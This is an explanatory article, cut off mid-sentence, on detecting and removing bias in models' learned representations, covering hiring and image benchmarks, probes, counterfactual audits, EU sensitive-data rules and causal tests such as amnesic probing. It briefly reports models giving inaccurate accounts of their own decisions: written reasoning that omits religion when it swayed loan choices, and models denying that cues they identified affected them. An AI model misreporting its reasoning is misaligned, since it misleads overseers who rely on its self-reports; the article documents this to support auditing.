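# Recognising and removing a known bias in a model's learned representations

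## What it means to recognise a bias and what it means to remove it

In machine learning, a bias is a systematic distortion that shifts a model's internal features or outputs in a consistent direction. It differs from random error, which averages out over many cases, and from the constant term of a network layer, which is also called a bias. Calling a shift a bias does not imply that it is unfair. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word the same way, for a shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and leaves it to a separate audit to determine whether the shift is unfair in the task at hand.

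The biasing attribute is the property that carries the distortion, such as an applicant's race or the background of a photograph. A developer who finds such a bias can try to remove the attribute from the model's internal features, or can leave it in and make sure that nothing downstream uses it. To choose between these, the developer needs to know what the model already does with the attribute, and the everyday words "recognise" and "remove" are too vague to help with that.

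### A bird classifier and a hiring model

Waterbirds is a standard benchmark made by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary image network on this set. It reached 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% in the worst of the four groups. When they left out the 240 training images that break the pattern, accuracy in the worst group fell to 33.4%.

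In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models play a hiring manager and answer yes or no to pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of candidates with Black names. Gender followed the same pattern, with most of the newer models favouring women.

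Salary estimates showed a different pattern in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each written in twelve versions with the same work history. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap comes from wording, because the male versions also used adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic". Where the effect of name, honorific and pronouns alone was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The two studies overlap only partly in the models they cover, but a developer should probably not assume that a bias favours the same group from one kind of decision to the next.

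### Representation and readout

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) splits a model into a feature extractor g and a head h, so that an input x gives the prediction h(g(x)). The vector g(x) is the representation, and h, the part that turns it into an output, is the readout. In the bird classifier, the natural place to split is just before the last layer. A language model can be split after any layer, and all the later layers then count as the readout.

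A developer can intervene on the input, the representation, the readout, or the behaviour of the finished model. Roder and Schweighofer tried intervening at each of these four places.

- At the input, their own method cuts out the birds and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds before training.
- At the representation, a method called CORAL trains the network so that the variances and covariances of its features match across groups.
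- At the readout, DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group.
- At the level of behaviour, they simply told Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to ignore the background.

| Where the fix acts | Fix | Worst-group accuracy, all groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, rare groups left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
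| Input | Background swapping | above 92% | 92.2% |
| Representation | CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Readout | DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Behaviour | Instruction to Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 70.6% |

The table covers only one dataset, and its last row comes from a different model that never trained on that dataset, so it is not a ranking of the four places. It does show that a fix can depend heavily on the data available. DFR does nearly as well as background swapping when there are some waterbirds on land to rebalance with, but worse than doing nothing when there are none.

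Researchers in this field commonly use three tools to examine a representation. One is a **probe**, a small, usually linear classifier that they train on a frozen model's activations to predict some attribute. If the probe predicts the attribute better than chance on held-out inputs, the representation encodes that attribute.

A **concept direction** is a direction in activation space along which an attribute varies. Researchers usually compute it by taking the average activation over inputs that have the attribute and subtracting the average over inputs that lack it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) get a direction for a single word this way, by subtracting the average activation for 99 other words. Adding a positive multiple of the direction to an activation pushes it towards the concept.

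*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes superposition, in which a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that addresses this problem by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each feature.

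### Three senses of "recognise"

Recognising a bias can mean that a model encodes the biasing attribute, that its computation uses the attribute to discount the distortion, or that it can report the bias. A model can do any one of these without the others.

Encoding is the weakest claim. Parikh and colleagues define it as above-chance decodability, and add that it need not mean the model represents demographic identity explicitly or uses it as a shortcut. Even an untrained network can meet this definition, so decodability alone does not show that a model recognises anything. Rubin and colleagues disturbed the activations of a language model at one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify the sentence. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels.

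Encoded information is also hard to remove. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studies image encoders that a text prompt can steer towards one part of a picture. Steering such an encoder away from a person redirected its attention, but probes could still decode demographic attributes from its features. The attributes became harder to decode only when the prompt pointed at the background.

Discounting a bias takes more than recognising it, and colour vision provides the clearest example. Orange light systematically distorts colour, making a grey card look orange to a camera, so identifying the card's true colour requires allowing for the light. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to name the surface colour of objects in rendered rooms, choosing among 1,600 colours under 279 different lights.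 The lights often shifted a colour by more than the distance to its nearest neighbour, so a network that ignored the lighting would often name the wrong colour. The networks were very accurate, even under lights they had not encountered before. Their accuracy fell sharply as the researchers removed cues to the lighting, as one would expect if the networks were using those cues to cancel the light's effect.

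In a later study, *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the lighting and the surface together, and found that it discounted the light better than human observers did. The network relied mostly on shading and shadows, while people rely on local contrast. In a follow-up, it could also learn to exploit noise that the rendering software leaves in an image. A correction based on that noise would presumably fail on real photographs, so a network can genuinely discount the light and still depend on an unreliable cue. The training data in all these experiments also contained the true surface colour, whereas hiring data rarely contain an applicant's true quality.

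Reporting a bias is different from both recognising it and removing it, and a model may well encode something it cannot report. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model early in its training encoded the location of the disturbance clearly enough for a probe to find it 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of base training, its answers were right 89.6% of the time, but that fell to 37.7% when the disturbance was at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

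A model can also be influenced by an attribute without reporting it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 loan applications with one added sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the added sentence changed the decision, its written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which models can recognise a bias but still produce it. The nine models tested could recognise the use of sensitive attributes equally well in simple conditional statements and in machine-learning pipelines, but they wrote far more pipelines than conditionals that relied on such attributes, even when the prompt told them not to use them.

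A model's report about itself is sometimes roughly accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models were fine-tuned to make choices using randomly assigned weights for each attribute, then asked how heavily they weighed each one. Their reports correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, compared with at most 0.10 for models without the fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned models were inspecting their own decision process or looking up a fact about their preferences that training had also stored.

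### The attribute and the distortion

A model can represent that an applicant is a woman without representing that a test score underestimates women, which is a measurement error of a particular size. MinnPost (2016) cites an analysis of almost 500,000 students, which found that women's college grades averaged 0.24 points higher on a four-point scale than those of men with equal scores on the SAT or ACT, the American college admission tests. An admissions model might encode sex perfectly but not encode this difference, or it might encode the difference in the readout's weights, where a probe for sex would not find it. The size of the bias is also disputed, since some people attribute the grade gap to the tests and others say that women choose easier courses.

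It also matters who knows about the distortion. Many methods assume that the developer does, an assumption that Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) list in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* among the obstacles to repairing models already in use. Often the developer does not know. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search found preferences concerning Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that earlier manual work had not covered. In the colour experiments, nobody told the network what the light was, and the information about the distortion was in the model itself. A developer who removes an attribute from a model like that may destroy a correction without knowing it existed.

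### A small worked example

Suppose an applicant's true quality is s, and the applicant belongs to group z, which is 0 or 1. The model holds two numbers:

x1 = s − 2z  
x2 = z

The model represents each applicant with two numbers. The first is a test score that runs two points low for group 1, and the second is the applicant's group, 0 or 1. If two applicants have equal quality, s = 7, the model represents the one in group 0 as (7, 0) and the one in group 1 as (5, 1).

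Now drop x2, as a developer worried about discrimination might. The readout has only x1 to go on and gives 7 and 5, so it marks group 1 two points low. A readout that computes x1 + 2·x2 gives 7 and 7. In general, a linear readout with weights w1 and w2 produces

w1·x1 + w2·x2 = w1·s + (w2 − 2·w1)·z

and the group drops out only when w2 = 2·w1. Any readout that responds to quality at all, and treats the groups alike, has to put weight on the group. Ignoring an attribute is therefore different from correcting for it, and here the correction needs the attribute. (Averaging the corrected output over both values of x2 does not help, since it only adds the same constant for everyone. Erasure in the full sense would also have to deal with the trace of z inside x1.)

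Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor. It doesn't predict the target by itself, but a model can use it to remove unwanted variation from another variable that does. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give nearly the same algebra, with X1 = Y − X2 and a best model that adds the two features to recover Y. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reverses the sign, so the model subtracts. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which a disease marker has a different baseline in men and women and a model that can subtract the baseline diagnoses more accurately. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a high importance score on a protected attribute does not prove that a model discriminates by it. The model may only be using the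 attribute to remove its effect from another variable.

Whether the corrected model "uses" the group depends on what we change. If we change an applicant's group from the start, x1 and x2 both change and the output stays at s. If we change only x2 inside the model, the output moves by two points. The model therefore uses x2 in the sense that x2 has a causal effect inside it, and the output is unbiased because of that effect.

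Courts have met the same problem with COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk, by about two points in the case of COMPAS. Wisconsin has adopted gender-specific tools for this reason.

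Leaving the attribute out is called fairness through unawareness. The better-known objection to it is that a model can recover the attribute from other inputs. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains this with the example of inferring gender from a name. This is a real problem, but in the worked example the harm can occur without any such recovery, because a readout that makes no use of z can still pass on the two-point shortfall in x1.

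"Removing" the bias is just as ambiguous. Parikh and colleagues distinguish an invariant representation, whose distribution is the same in every group, from an invariant model, whose prediction does not change when the attribute changes and everything else is held fixed. The readout x1 + 2·x2 gives applicants of equal true quality the same score, even though the representation it uses encodes the group completely. This readout is an invariant model if "everything else" means true quality, but not if it means the test score.

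In the opposite case, ignoring the attribute is right. Suppose the test is fair, so that x1 = s, but the readout has learned x1 − 2·x2 from prejudiced past decisions. Dropping x2 then removes the bias. The background in Waterbirds is closer to this case, and so, as far as anyone can tell, is a name on a résumé. But this readout gives the same two applicants 7 and 5, just as the undercorrected test score did, so a developer who sees only those outputs cannot tell whether to withhold the attribute from the readout or make sure the readout has it.

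## Detecting a bias and measuring its size

Detecting a bias starts with the model's outputs, because a developer has to find a shift in them before anyone can explain it, although outputs alone aren't enough to decide whether to withhold an attribute. The developer can turn a suspicion such as "the model seems unfair to women" into a measurement such as "replacing a man's name with a woman's lowers the acceptance rate by one percentage point." The measurement includes an attribute, a direction and a size, so other people can check it and the developer can compare the results of a later fix with it.

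### Counterfactual pairs

The most direct test uses counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs of inputs that differ only in the biasing attribute. For a hiring model, the developer writes a profile, copies it, changes the name, and submits the two versions, A and B, separately. The size of the bias is the share of all pairs in which the model accepts only A, minus the share in which it accepts only B.

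Suppose the developer runs 4,000 pairs and 200 of them (5%) get different decisions, 120 in favour of A and 80 in favour of B. The gap is 40/4,000, or one percentage point. Only the 200 pairs with different decisions help to determine whether the gap is real. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, calculates how often a fair coin would split those 200 at least this unevenly. The difference is 40/√200 = 2.8 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 200 audits.

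To plan an audit, the developer needs the number of pairs in advance. If ψ is the share of pairs that get different decisions and δ is the gap, the required number is

n = (1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With ψ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n is about 3,900 pairs. Since n is roughly 7.85·ψ/δ², a gap half as large requires four times as many pairs, or about 15,700. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo would require about 870 pairs at the same rate of disagreement.

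Pairing takes far fewer applicants. If the two versions used unrelated applicants, and about half of them were accepted, detecting a gap of one percentage point in acceptance rates would take around 39,000 applicants in each group.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. A language model that samples its answers can accept a profile on one run and reject the same profile on the next, which raises ψ without changing δ. Running some pairs of identical profiles measures this noise. If it raises ψ to 20%, detecting the one-point gap also requires 15,700 pairs.

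An average gap of zero can result from opposite biases that cancel out. If 100 pairs favour men and 100 favour women, the average is even, yet the name may have changed one decision in twenty. For example, the model might prefer men for engineering posts and women for nursing posts. Developers should therefore break the result down by type of job. They should also count refusals separately, since an average over answered prompts leaves them out. The prompts should resemble those used in deployment, because realistic context can change the result of a hiring audit.

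### Worst-group accuracy

Changing a name is easy, but changing the background of a photograph without disturbing anything else is harder. Where the correct labels are known, developers can instead compare error rates across groups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, define a group as one combination of label and biasing attribute, such as waterbirds on land, and give the usual measure:

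worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups, of (correct predictions in the group) / (size of the group)

A model can have high overall accuracy but very low accuracy in its worst group. An ordinary network that Li and colleagues trained on CheXpert, a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, had an accuracy of 89.8% overall and 31.2% in its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to identify a celebrity's hair colour and the biasing attribute is gender, the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%.

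The measure can be low because a group's images are hard, with no bias involved. It also depends on the rarest group, which is usually tiny. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports results on UrbanCars, a vehicle benchmark with two biasing attributes, the background and an object pasted in beside the car. In single runs, its scores for the worst group in which both attributes break the pattern are all multiples of 1/62, so that group presumably has 62 test images. Each image then moves the score by 1.6 points, and the 38.7% reported for a plain classifier could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. Taking the minimum of several noisy scores also makes the result look somewhat worse than it is.

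### What direct questions miss

Asking a language model about its attitudes is easy but close to useless for detecting bias, judging by *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 first took three standard tests. It correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of the ambiguous items in BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias, and showed little or no bias on the other two tests.

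They then ran two indirect tests on eight models, all trained with human feedback: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four open models built on Llama. The tests used 33,600 distinct prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

The first is a word association test, adapted from one that psychologists use on people. The prompt gives the model two group words and a shuffled list of other words, and asks it to write one of the group words next to each. The score is

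bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

so that 0 means no association and 1 a complete one. In one run, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to girls were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. With "black" and "white" and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which scores 1.

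In the second test, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Neither answer is wrong on its own, but over many runs an unbiased model should suggest each arrangement half the time.

Each test found statistically significant biases on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though a few favoured the stigmatised group, such as gay candidates. Race showed the strongest effects in both tests. The decision biases were weaker than the word associations. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any.

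Asking a model to compare candidates seems to bring out more bias. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write one profile and answer yes or no, much of the bias went away. It agreed that female students should study science 91% of the time, against 100% for the humanities. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions, so its results might have been different if the models had chosen between applicants. An audit's format should match the tool's task, so a tool that ranks applicants should be tested with comparisons.

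It is less clear how well the word test predicts decisions. Bai and colleagues put both tasks into one prompt for GPT-4 and found that a one-unit rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the word list may have influenced the decision that followed it, and the researchers wrote the decisions to match the words. Association scores computed from OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into vectors, predicted the decisions less well than GPT-4's own word choices. This is a reason not to measure a bias only in a representation, although the vectors came from different models than the one making the decisions.

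All eight models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the measured bias sizes are a poor guide to those in current models, as the change between older and newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues suggests. Even for current models, showing no bias on direct questions is not enough to conclude that a model is unbiased.

### When the test is distorted

A benchmark can have the same bias as the model it measures. Gender bias benchmarks for image models mostly use real photographs, in which men and women appear with different objects in different places. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) reduced the photographs in four such benchmarks to one feature at a time and trained classifiers to predict the person's gender from that feature alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

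| Feature left in | Accuracy at guessing gender, across the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| List of objects in the picture | 70.6% to 81.3% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58.3% to 66.3% |
| Colour, as an 8 × 8 thumbnail | 56.3% to 68.0% |
| Lighting | 49.9% to 60.1% |

If a model answers "yes" more often for men when asked whether the person in a picture could become a salesperson, it may be responding to the man or to the desk beside him. To test how much this matters, Hirota and colleagues edited the photographs slightly and measured the bias again. Their bias score for models that answer questions is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed this score by up to 49%, and weakly blurring the background changed it by up to 175%. Changing the brightness, which is barely related to gender in most of these benchmarks,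 changed it by less than 10%. The edits could also change how the models ranked. On one benchmark, hiding some objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

The largest percentages can mislead because they are relative to the original score. A model whose gap moves from one point to minus 0.7 has changed by 170%, but by only 1.7 points. Hirota and colleagues excluded only gaps below half a point. Which gap to measure also depends on its purpose. If women will also be photographed with different objects from men once the model is deployed, the distorted score may predict the treatment they get, even though attributing the whole gap to gender would be wrong. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know the cause, since a fix aimed at gender would leave the model's response to desks unchanged.

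Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such correlations, because no one can label and balance every background and colour, and image generators introduce biases of their own. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to small edits. They consider a bias score of 0.05 that changes by 10% better evidence of low bias than a score of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + α × sensitivity), but it gives the first of those two models the lower score only if α is above 2.

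Averaging causes a different distortion. Real prompts contain opinions, examples and pleas that can push a model either way. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran each test three times: with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue flipped to favour option B. They tested seven kinds of cue on five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, using three benchmarks: BBQ, everyday dilemmas, and a triage task about which group of people to save.

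On average, a cue moved the choice rate by 12 to 18 points. Repeating a test with no cue moved it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so very little of the shift was noise. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time in a set of BBQ questions. Adding a sentence suggesting that a thoughtful assistant would favour that group raised the figure to 95%, and the same sentence about the other group lowered it to 2%. An audit that reported only the average for the two cues, 48.5%, would show almost no effect, because that is close to the original 47%.

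Even when nothing cancels, a neutral score can mislead. In 44% of the triage cases and 39% of the BBQ cases where the model chose evenly without a cue, it responded significantly more to cues in one direction than in the other. Correcting for the large number of tests lowers these figures to 43% and 29%. Some cues also backfired. Asked to save five young people or six old ones, DeepSeek normally saved the larger group, but when urged to save the old, it chose the young in six of eight trials. Backfires made up 18% of significant effects in the triage task, 11% in BBQ and almost none in the everyday dilemmas. In 78% of a sample of backfires, the model answered a follow-up question by identifying the cue and denying that it had affected its choice, so models' own accounts are a poor substitute for the second and third runs.

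Pooling benchmarks can hide correlations that run in opposite directions. Blandfort and colleagues found that models with a stronger initial preference were easier to push away from it in BBQ and the everyday dilemmas (correlations of −0.37 and −0.36), but easier to push further towards it in the triage task (+0.26). Across all three benchmarks, the correlation was −0.05.

### Finding a bias that nobody suspected

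All these tests start from a named attribute. Two other methods use only the ordinary class labels to search the model's representation for candidate attributes.

Mertia and colleagues look for images of different classes that the model represents as unusually similar. In UrbanCars, each kind of vehicle usually appears with its own background and its own pasted object, so when two different kinds share a background, one of them is an exception to the pattern. An encoder that responds strongly to backgrounds will represent the two images as similar. CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, does this. The average similarity between two pictures was 0.630 when they had the same class and background, 0.589 when only the background differed, and 0.584 when only the class differed. The background therefore affected CLIP's representations nearly as much as the vehicle did.

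Mertia and colleagues kept the 986 most similar of 16 million pairs of images from different classes. The images shared at least one of the two biasing attributes in 94.8% of these pairs, compared with 18.1% of all the pairs, and shared both in 47.6%, compared with 0.9%. The researchers used the attribute labels only to check the result.

The method of Li and colleagues looks for clusters within a class. Let the label y and the biasing attribute a each be +1 or −1, and let them agree in a share ρ of the training data. Leaving out noise, the model represents each input as (B·a, y), where B is the strength of the attribute relative to the core feature. The average member of class y then sits at ((2ρ − 1)·B·y, y), dragged to one side by the majority. An exception, with a = −y, sits at (−B·y, y). Comparing its distances to the two class averages shows that it lies closer to the wrong one whenever

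(2ρ − 1)·B² > 1

The developer can therefore collect the members of a class that lie nearer to another class's average than to their own and treat them as the minority group. With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, this works once B exceeds about 1.05. With ρ = 0.6, the attribute must be more than twice as strong as the core feature, so the method will miss weaker biases. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

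They then used the groups they had found to correct the model. The groups were evidently close to the right ones, since average worst-group accuracy on four image and text benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 82.0%, the same as for GroupDRO, a training method that had the true attribute labels. On the chest X-rays it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for GroupDRO.

However, neither method identifies the attribute, and a person who looks at the clusters can name it wrongly. Li and colleagues list hair colour as the bias they found in CelebA, although hair colour is what the model is supposed to predict in their main experiment. Similar images of different classes may also just be hard to tell apart. These methods therefore only suggest a bias, which the developer still has to confirm with counterfactual pairs or labelled groups.

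### Labels, and whether a developer may collect them

Most fixes require some information about the attribute. GroupDRO needs a label for it on every training example, and last-layer retraining (DFR) needs labels on a smaller set. Mertia and colleagues compared five earlier methods for correcting a frozen image model. One requires the developer to name the attribute, three use a language model to guess it, and one needs neither. The guesses can be poor. A language model can infer that certain vehicles tend to appear against certain backgrounds, but not that the makers of UrbanCars pasted an object into each picture.

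European law treats labels for race, religion, health or sexual orientation as sensitive data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not on that list, though ordinary data protection rules still cover them. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes how the EU's AI Act obliges providers to examine their datasets for biases and take measures to correct them. But the original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose.

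The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widened the permission. Under the European Union's *Article 4a*, which the amendment added to the Act, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
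- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have worked.

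Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may now do the same under the same conditions. The bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige these organisations to look for bias. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, explain that harmful biases can also come from the deployer, or from systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

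The first condition probably affects the choice of test. A name-swap audit with invented profiles uses no real person's ethnicity, so a developer who could answer the question that way would struggle to justify collecting real data. Measuring worst-group accuracy on actual applicants usually does require real data. The deletion rule fits badly with some corrections. A readout that adds back two points for members of one group needs each new applicant's group as an input for as long as it runs, and a permission that ends when the bias "has been corrected" may not cover that use.

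## Testing whether an encoded bias drives the output

A measured gap shows that changing the attribute changes the model's decisions, and a successful probe shows that the representation encodes the attribute. Together, these results don't establish that the encoded attribute causes the gap. For example, a hiring model might encode an applicant's sex perfectly but mark women down because of the adjectives in their résumés. Erasing sex from the representation could leave that gap unchanged. To test whether the encoded attribute causes the gap, the developer has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

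### Why a successful probe does not show use

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so it can pick up information that the readout ignores. Suppose the readout is linear, with output u·h for a representation h, and the attribute varies along a direction w of length 1. Moving the representation a distance a along w changes the output by

a·(u·w)

The probe's accuracy depends on how cleanly w separates the groups, but the attribute's effect on the output depends on the angle between w and u. If w and u are at right angles, the attribute has no effect on the output, even if the probe is correct every time.

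*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which probes predicted linguistically meaningless noise labels better than chance, and others in which models encoded properties their task did not require. Some models that have learned not to act on a bias even encode it more strongly than before.

Elazar and colleagues treat a linear probe that does no better than chance as proof that the model cannot use the attribute. That inference is safe only if the part of the model that uses the representation is also linear. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear probe misses.

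### Removing the attribute and watching behaviour

Amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues propose, has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Remove the direction that the probe relies on. For a yes-or-no attribute and probe weights w, this means replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)·w, after which that probe gives every input the same answer.
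3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe beats guessing the commonest class by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the cleaned representation to the rest of the model and measure the change in its output.

One study removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and counted how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, the study also removed the same number of random directions, since removing many directions from a representation does some damage whichever ones they are.

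| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
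| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT clearly uses parts of speech in this experiment. A probe can also identify where phrases start with 85% accuracy from BERT's representations, but removing that information did not harm its performance. Across all six properties tested, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model was only 0.09. Six properties are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer should not rank biases by how easy they are to decode.

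The comparison with removing random directions matters most when the method removes many directions. Removing grammatical relations between words from BERT's representations took out 738 of their 768 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%. Accuracy was still only 12% after removing 738 random directions, so the test provides little evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words.

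The result also depends on the input and the layer tested. The figures in the table are for words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The model may also have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer but not in the last one.

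A second control checks whether the method removed too much. Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back to the model alongside the cleaned representation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken out other useful information. This problem is likely with social attributes too. Removing race from a lending model could also remove some of its information about income, which would change its decisions even if it had never used race.

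When testing for a bias, the developer should measure the gap between groups as well as accuracy, because removing the attribute can lower accuracy without changing the gap. A change in the output shows only that the model used the attribute. It may have done so to correct a distortion, as in the earlier example of a test that scored one group two points too low.

### Swapping activations between counterfactual pairs

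Another test, usually called activation patching, puts part of one run of the model into another. The developer takes a counterfactual pair, A and B, runs the model on A and saves the activations at a chosen place. The developer then runs the model on B, overwrites the activations at that place with the saved ones, and lets the later layers continue. The usual measure is

recovery = (output of B after the swap − output of B) / (output of A − output of B)

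A recovery of 0 means the swapped part makes no difference, and 1 means it accounts for the whole difference between A and B.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used this test on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a key to" with the name that appears only once. Swapping the output of a single attention head, one of 144 components that move information between words, gave a recovery of 1.02. Recovery can exceed the whole difference because other heads have the opposite effect, including one in the next layer with a recovery of −0.54.

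A swap inserts values that the model itself produced, so it tests the attribute's effect at its natural strength. But it carries over everything that differs between the two inputs at that place in the model, including wording, so the inputs have to match closely apart from the attribute.

It helps to first measure the difference between the outputs of A and B, which is the denominator when calculating recovery. If the outputs are nearly the same, recovery means dividing by almost zero, and there is little for a swap to explain. A small difference can still hide two large effects that cancel, which swapping one component at a time may reveal.

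### Ablating single features

Removing a whole attribute does not show which parts of the representation carry its effect. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer test, since a researcher can ablate a few of their features by subtracting each one's strength f times its direction d:

h′ = h − Σ f·d, summed over the chosen features

Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found, for each of sixteen names, a feature that was much more active when that name was the answer. Ablating one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.8, and hardly affected sentences with other answers. Yet when fifteen were ablated at once, the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time. Together those features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the model evidently stored the names elsewhere too.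 Similarly, if ablating a "gender feature" doesn't change the output, the model may have other copies of the gender information.

A feature can look specific to an attribute without being important. Among the ten name features Munigety examined, those that best distinguished their name's role tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56).

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model relies on the same features as a probe. Their probe detects whether a statement is true, so the study is relevant here for its testing method rather than for findings about social bias. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and examined layer 20 just before the model answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is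 perfect).

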